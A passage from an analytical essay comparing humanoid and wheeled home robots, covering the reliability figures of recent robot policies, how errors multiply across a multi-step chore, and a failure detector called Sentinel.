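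Wheels also have practical advantages. A wheeled robot usually stays where it is when its motors stop, but a humanoid falls. *HuGe* reports that overheated joints could shut its robot down during teleoperation, and that the robot hung from a safety frame during real-world experiments. The robot also became unsteady while grasping the bottle, partly because its hands were heavy, and failed attempts to pick up the bottle accounted for half of its failures. If the centre of mass of Meta's 48 kg, 1.5-metre Max prototype is halfway up, a fall to the floor would release about 300 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 3 metres, which could injure a toddler or a dog in a home.

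However, the wheeled Stretch robot in Pinto's experiments could not work much above one metre and began to tip when it pulled on a high handle. A heavier base or a longer arm would help with both problems, but the robot still could not climb stairs.

Two prominent companies have avoided committing to any one type of robot body. One of them, Physical Intelligence, which developed π0 and π0.5, expects a model trained on many tasks and many robots to serve as a foundation for new jobs, as language models do. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) argues that the hardest problem in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new place, rather than agility or dexterity. If that is right, legs don't address the hardest problem, because a robot that can climb the stairs still has to find out where a particular family keeps its cups.

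Some of the humanoid research supports this view. In Alibaba's trials on the G1, π0.5 completed 16 of 40 trials, the most of any competing model. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, from a series of models designed for humanoids, completed 3. EgoHumanoid is π0.5 with further training. A company can therefore build a model for many bodies first and put it on a humanoid later, when humanoids are cheaper or safer. ARI gains little from betting on humanoids if its competitors can adapt their models to humanoids easily.

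Figure takes the opposite view and designs the model and the body together. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a single policy takes input from cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and the position of every joint, and controls the whole body down to individual fingers. The palm cameras and touch sensors were new to the robot. Developers of a model that has to run on any manufacturer's arm can't assume it will have either. The investment research firm Sacra sees this as a risk for Generalist AI, because the best dexterity may depend on such hardware. Sacra also notes that designing the two together has a drawback for customers, who become tied to one robot and one supplier.

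This argument supports good sensors and close work between hardware and software teams, but it doesn't support legs, because a wheeled robot could have the same hands. ARI's stronger case is probably commercial. If customers want one machine that can eventually do everything in a house with stairs, a company that starts with humanoids will have years of practice with balance by the time robot hands are good enough.

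### How errors multiply over a long chore

Any home robot has to be reliable, whatever its shape and training data. If the steps of a chore are independent, their success rates multiply, so a robot that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes a ten-step chore about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To finish it 90% of the time, the robot needs to succeed at about 99% of steps (0.9^(1/10)). That requires a tenfold cut in the failure rate per step, from 10% to 1%, and most of that improvement has to come after demonstrations already look good.

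The humanoid results are well below this level. EgoHumanoid's robot carried a toy to another table in 55% of trials. The task is scored in four steps, so the robot averaged 86% per step, and at that rate it would complete a ten-step chore about 22% of the time. λ0 finished 62.5% of its tasks, so it would finish three in a row about a quarter of the time. *HumanEgo*'s 92.5% is for fixed arms, and at that rate they would finish ten tasks in a row 46% of the time. Figure's humanoid finished 56% of whole tasks in homes that were new to it.

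An average success rate per step can hide which step causes the most failures. In EgoHumanoid's cart task, the robot reached the shelf every time, grasped the toy in 60% of trials, put it in the cart in five-sixths of those, and then always pushed the cart away. Grasping the toy 95% of the time would raise the overall success rate from 50% to 79%, while better walking would not raise it at all. Most of the room for improvement was in the hands, which ARI's investor said were the company's focus.

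GEN-1 comes closest to the required level. It succeeds 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for the company's previous model, and works up to three times faster, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). The company calls these "production-level success rates" (Ars Technica, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, 2026). Elite Robots (2026), which supplied robot arms for the project, reports more than 1,800 block stackings and more than 200 box foldings without anyone stepping in. The rule of three for trials without a failure puts the failure rate below about 0.2% for block stacking and about 1.5% for box folding.

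These figures show that a policy pretrained without robot data can become very reliable at one task repeated on a fixed arm. In a kitchen, however, the ten steps of a chore differ from each other and change from day to day, and the robot would need a 99% success rate on each, including steps it has never practised in that room.

A robot can also become more reliable by noticing its mistakes. In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) argues that current policies are much less reliable than humans and that more training data will not be enough, because robots in homes will always encounter situations that the data did not cover. He proposes software that runs alongside the policy.

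His failure detector, Sentinel, checks for inconsistent plans and lack of progress. Many policies plan a short stretch of movement, carry out the first part and then plan again, so each new plan overlaps with the previous one. If a policy plans 16 actions and carries out 8, the last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. If the two versions agree, the policy is probably in a familiar situation. If one goes left around a chair and the next goes right, something is wrong. Sentinel measures how much the two sets of possible actions differ and raises an alarm when the difference is larger than in successful runs. This check misses a robot that consistently does nothing, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the task is progressing.

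Together, the two checks caught over 97% of failures in tests with simulated and real robots, without any prior examples of failures. An alarm at any time during a failed run counts as a catch, so the figure includes alarms that came too late to prevent the failure.

How much a detector helps depends on whether the robot can try again. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time, the detector catches 97% of failures, and the robot then gets one more attempt with the same odds. The chance of completing a step becomes

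0.9 + 0.1 × 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.987

and the ten-step chore succeeds 88% of the time instead of 35%. If half of the failures can't be undone, such as a broken glass, the figure is only 56%. If the failure is a fall, the robot may be unable to continue at all. This is one more advantage of a stable base: a wheeled robot that misses a cup can back up and reach again.

The formula also assumes that steps don't affect each other, which Agia points out is often false. A robot may pick up a cup successfully by the rim and then find that it can't place it in the rack without letting go. His remedy is to choose the movements for all the steps together. For each skill, training produces an estimate *Q* of how likely a particular movement is to succeed, and the planner looks for the movements that maximise

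*Q*₁ × *Q*₂ × … × *Q*_n

The planner might accept a slightly harder grasp on the handle, with an estimated chance of success of 0.90 instead of 0.95, because that grasp raises the chance of placing the cup from 0.5 to 0.9. The product of the two chances rises from 0.48 to 0.81. The planner needs to predict reasonably well where each movement will leave the object, which is easier for a rigid object on a table than for a wet sponge.

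### Results that would count against the bet

The claim about human data would be in doubt if curves like λ0's levelled off well before the robot became useful, say at 70% or 80% of tasks, while more robot data kept helping. It would also be in doubt if a robot-only policy matched the mixed one when both teams worked the same number of hours. For fixed arms, *HumanEgo* found that human data alone did better than robot data alone for the same recording time. For a humanoid, the *λ0* paper averages the earlier results for closing a laptop and pulling a curtain, and the average favours robot data. With about two hours of labour per task for each policy, the one trained on robot data scored 60% and the one trained on recordings of people scored 53%, but with 20 trials per policy the gap could be chance. None of the four main humanoid studies compared a robot-only policy with a mixed one for equal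 labour.

Robots that gather their own data could also weaken the claim. If a company had thousands of robots at work and could learn from their successes and failures, its data would match the robots' bodies exactly and include force and mistakes. Recordings of people might then matter only at the start, which would make ARI's bet on them less important over time.

The decisive test of the humanoid claim would be to train a humanoid and a wheeled robot with equally good hands on the same human recordings, run both in the same unfamiliar homes, and compare finished chores, accidents and cost. If the wheeled robot did as well on one floor, only the humanoid's abilities on stairs and in tight spaces could justify its extra cost and risk. GEN-1's results on ordinary robot arms already count somewhat against the humanoid, since they show that much human experience can be useful to a machine that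 looks nothing like a person. But those results come from workbenches, where a humanoid has the least advantage.
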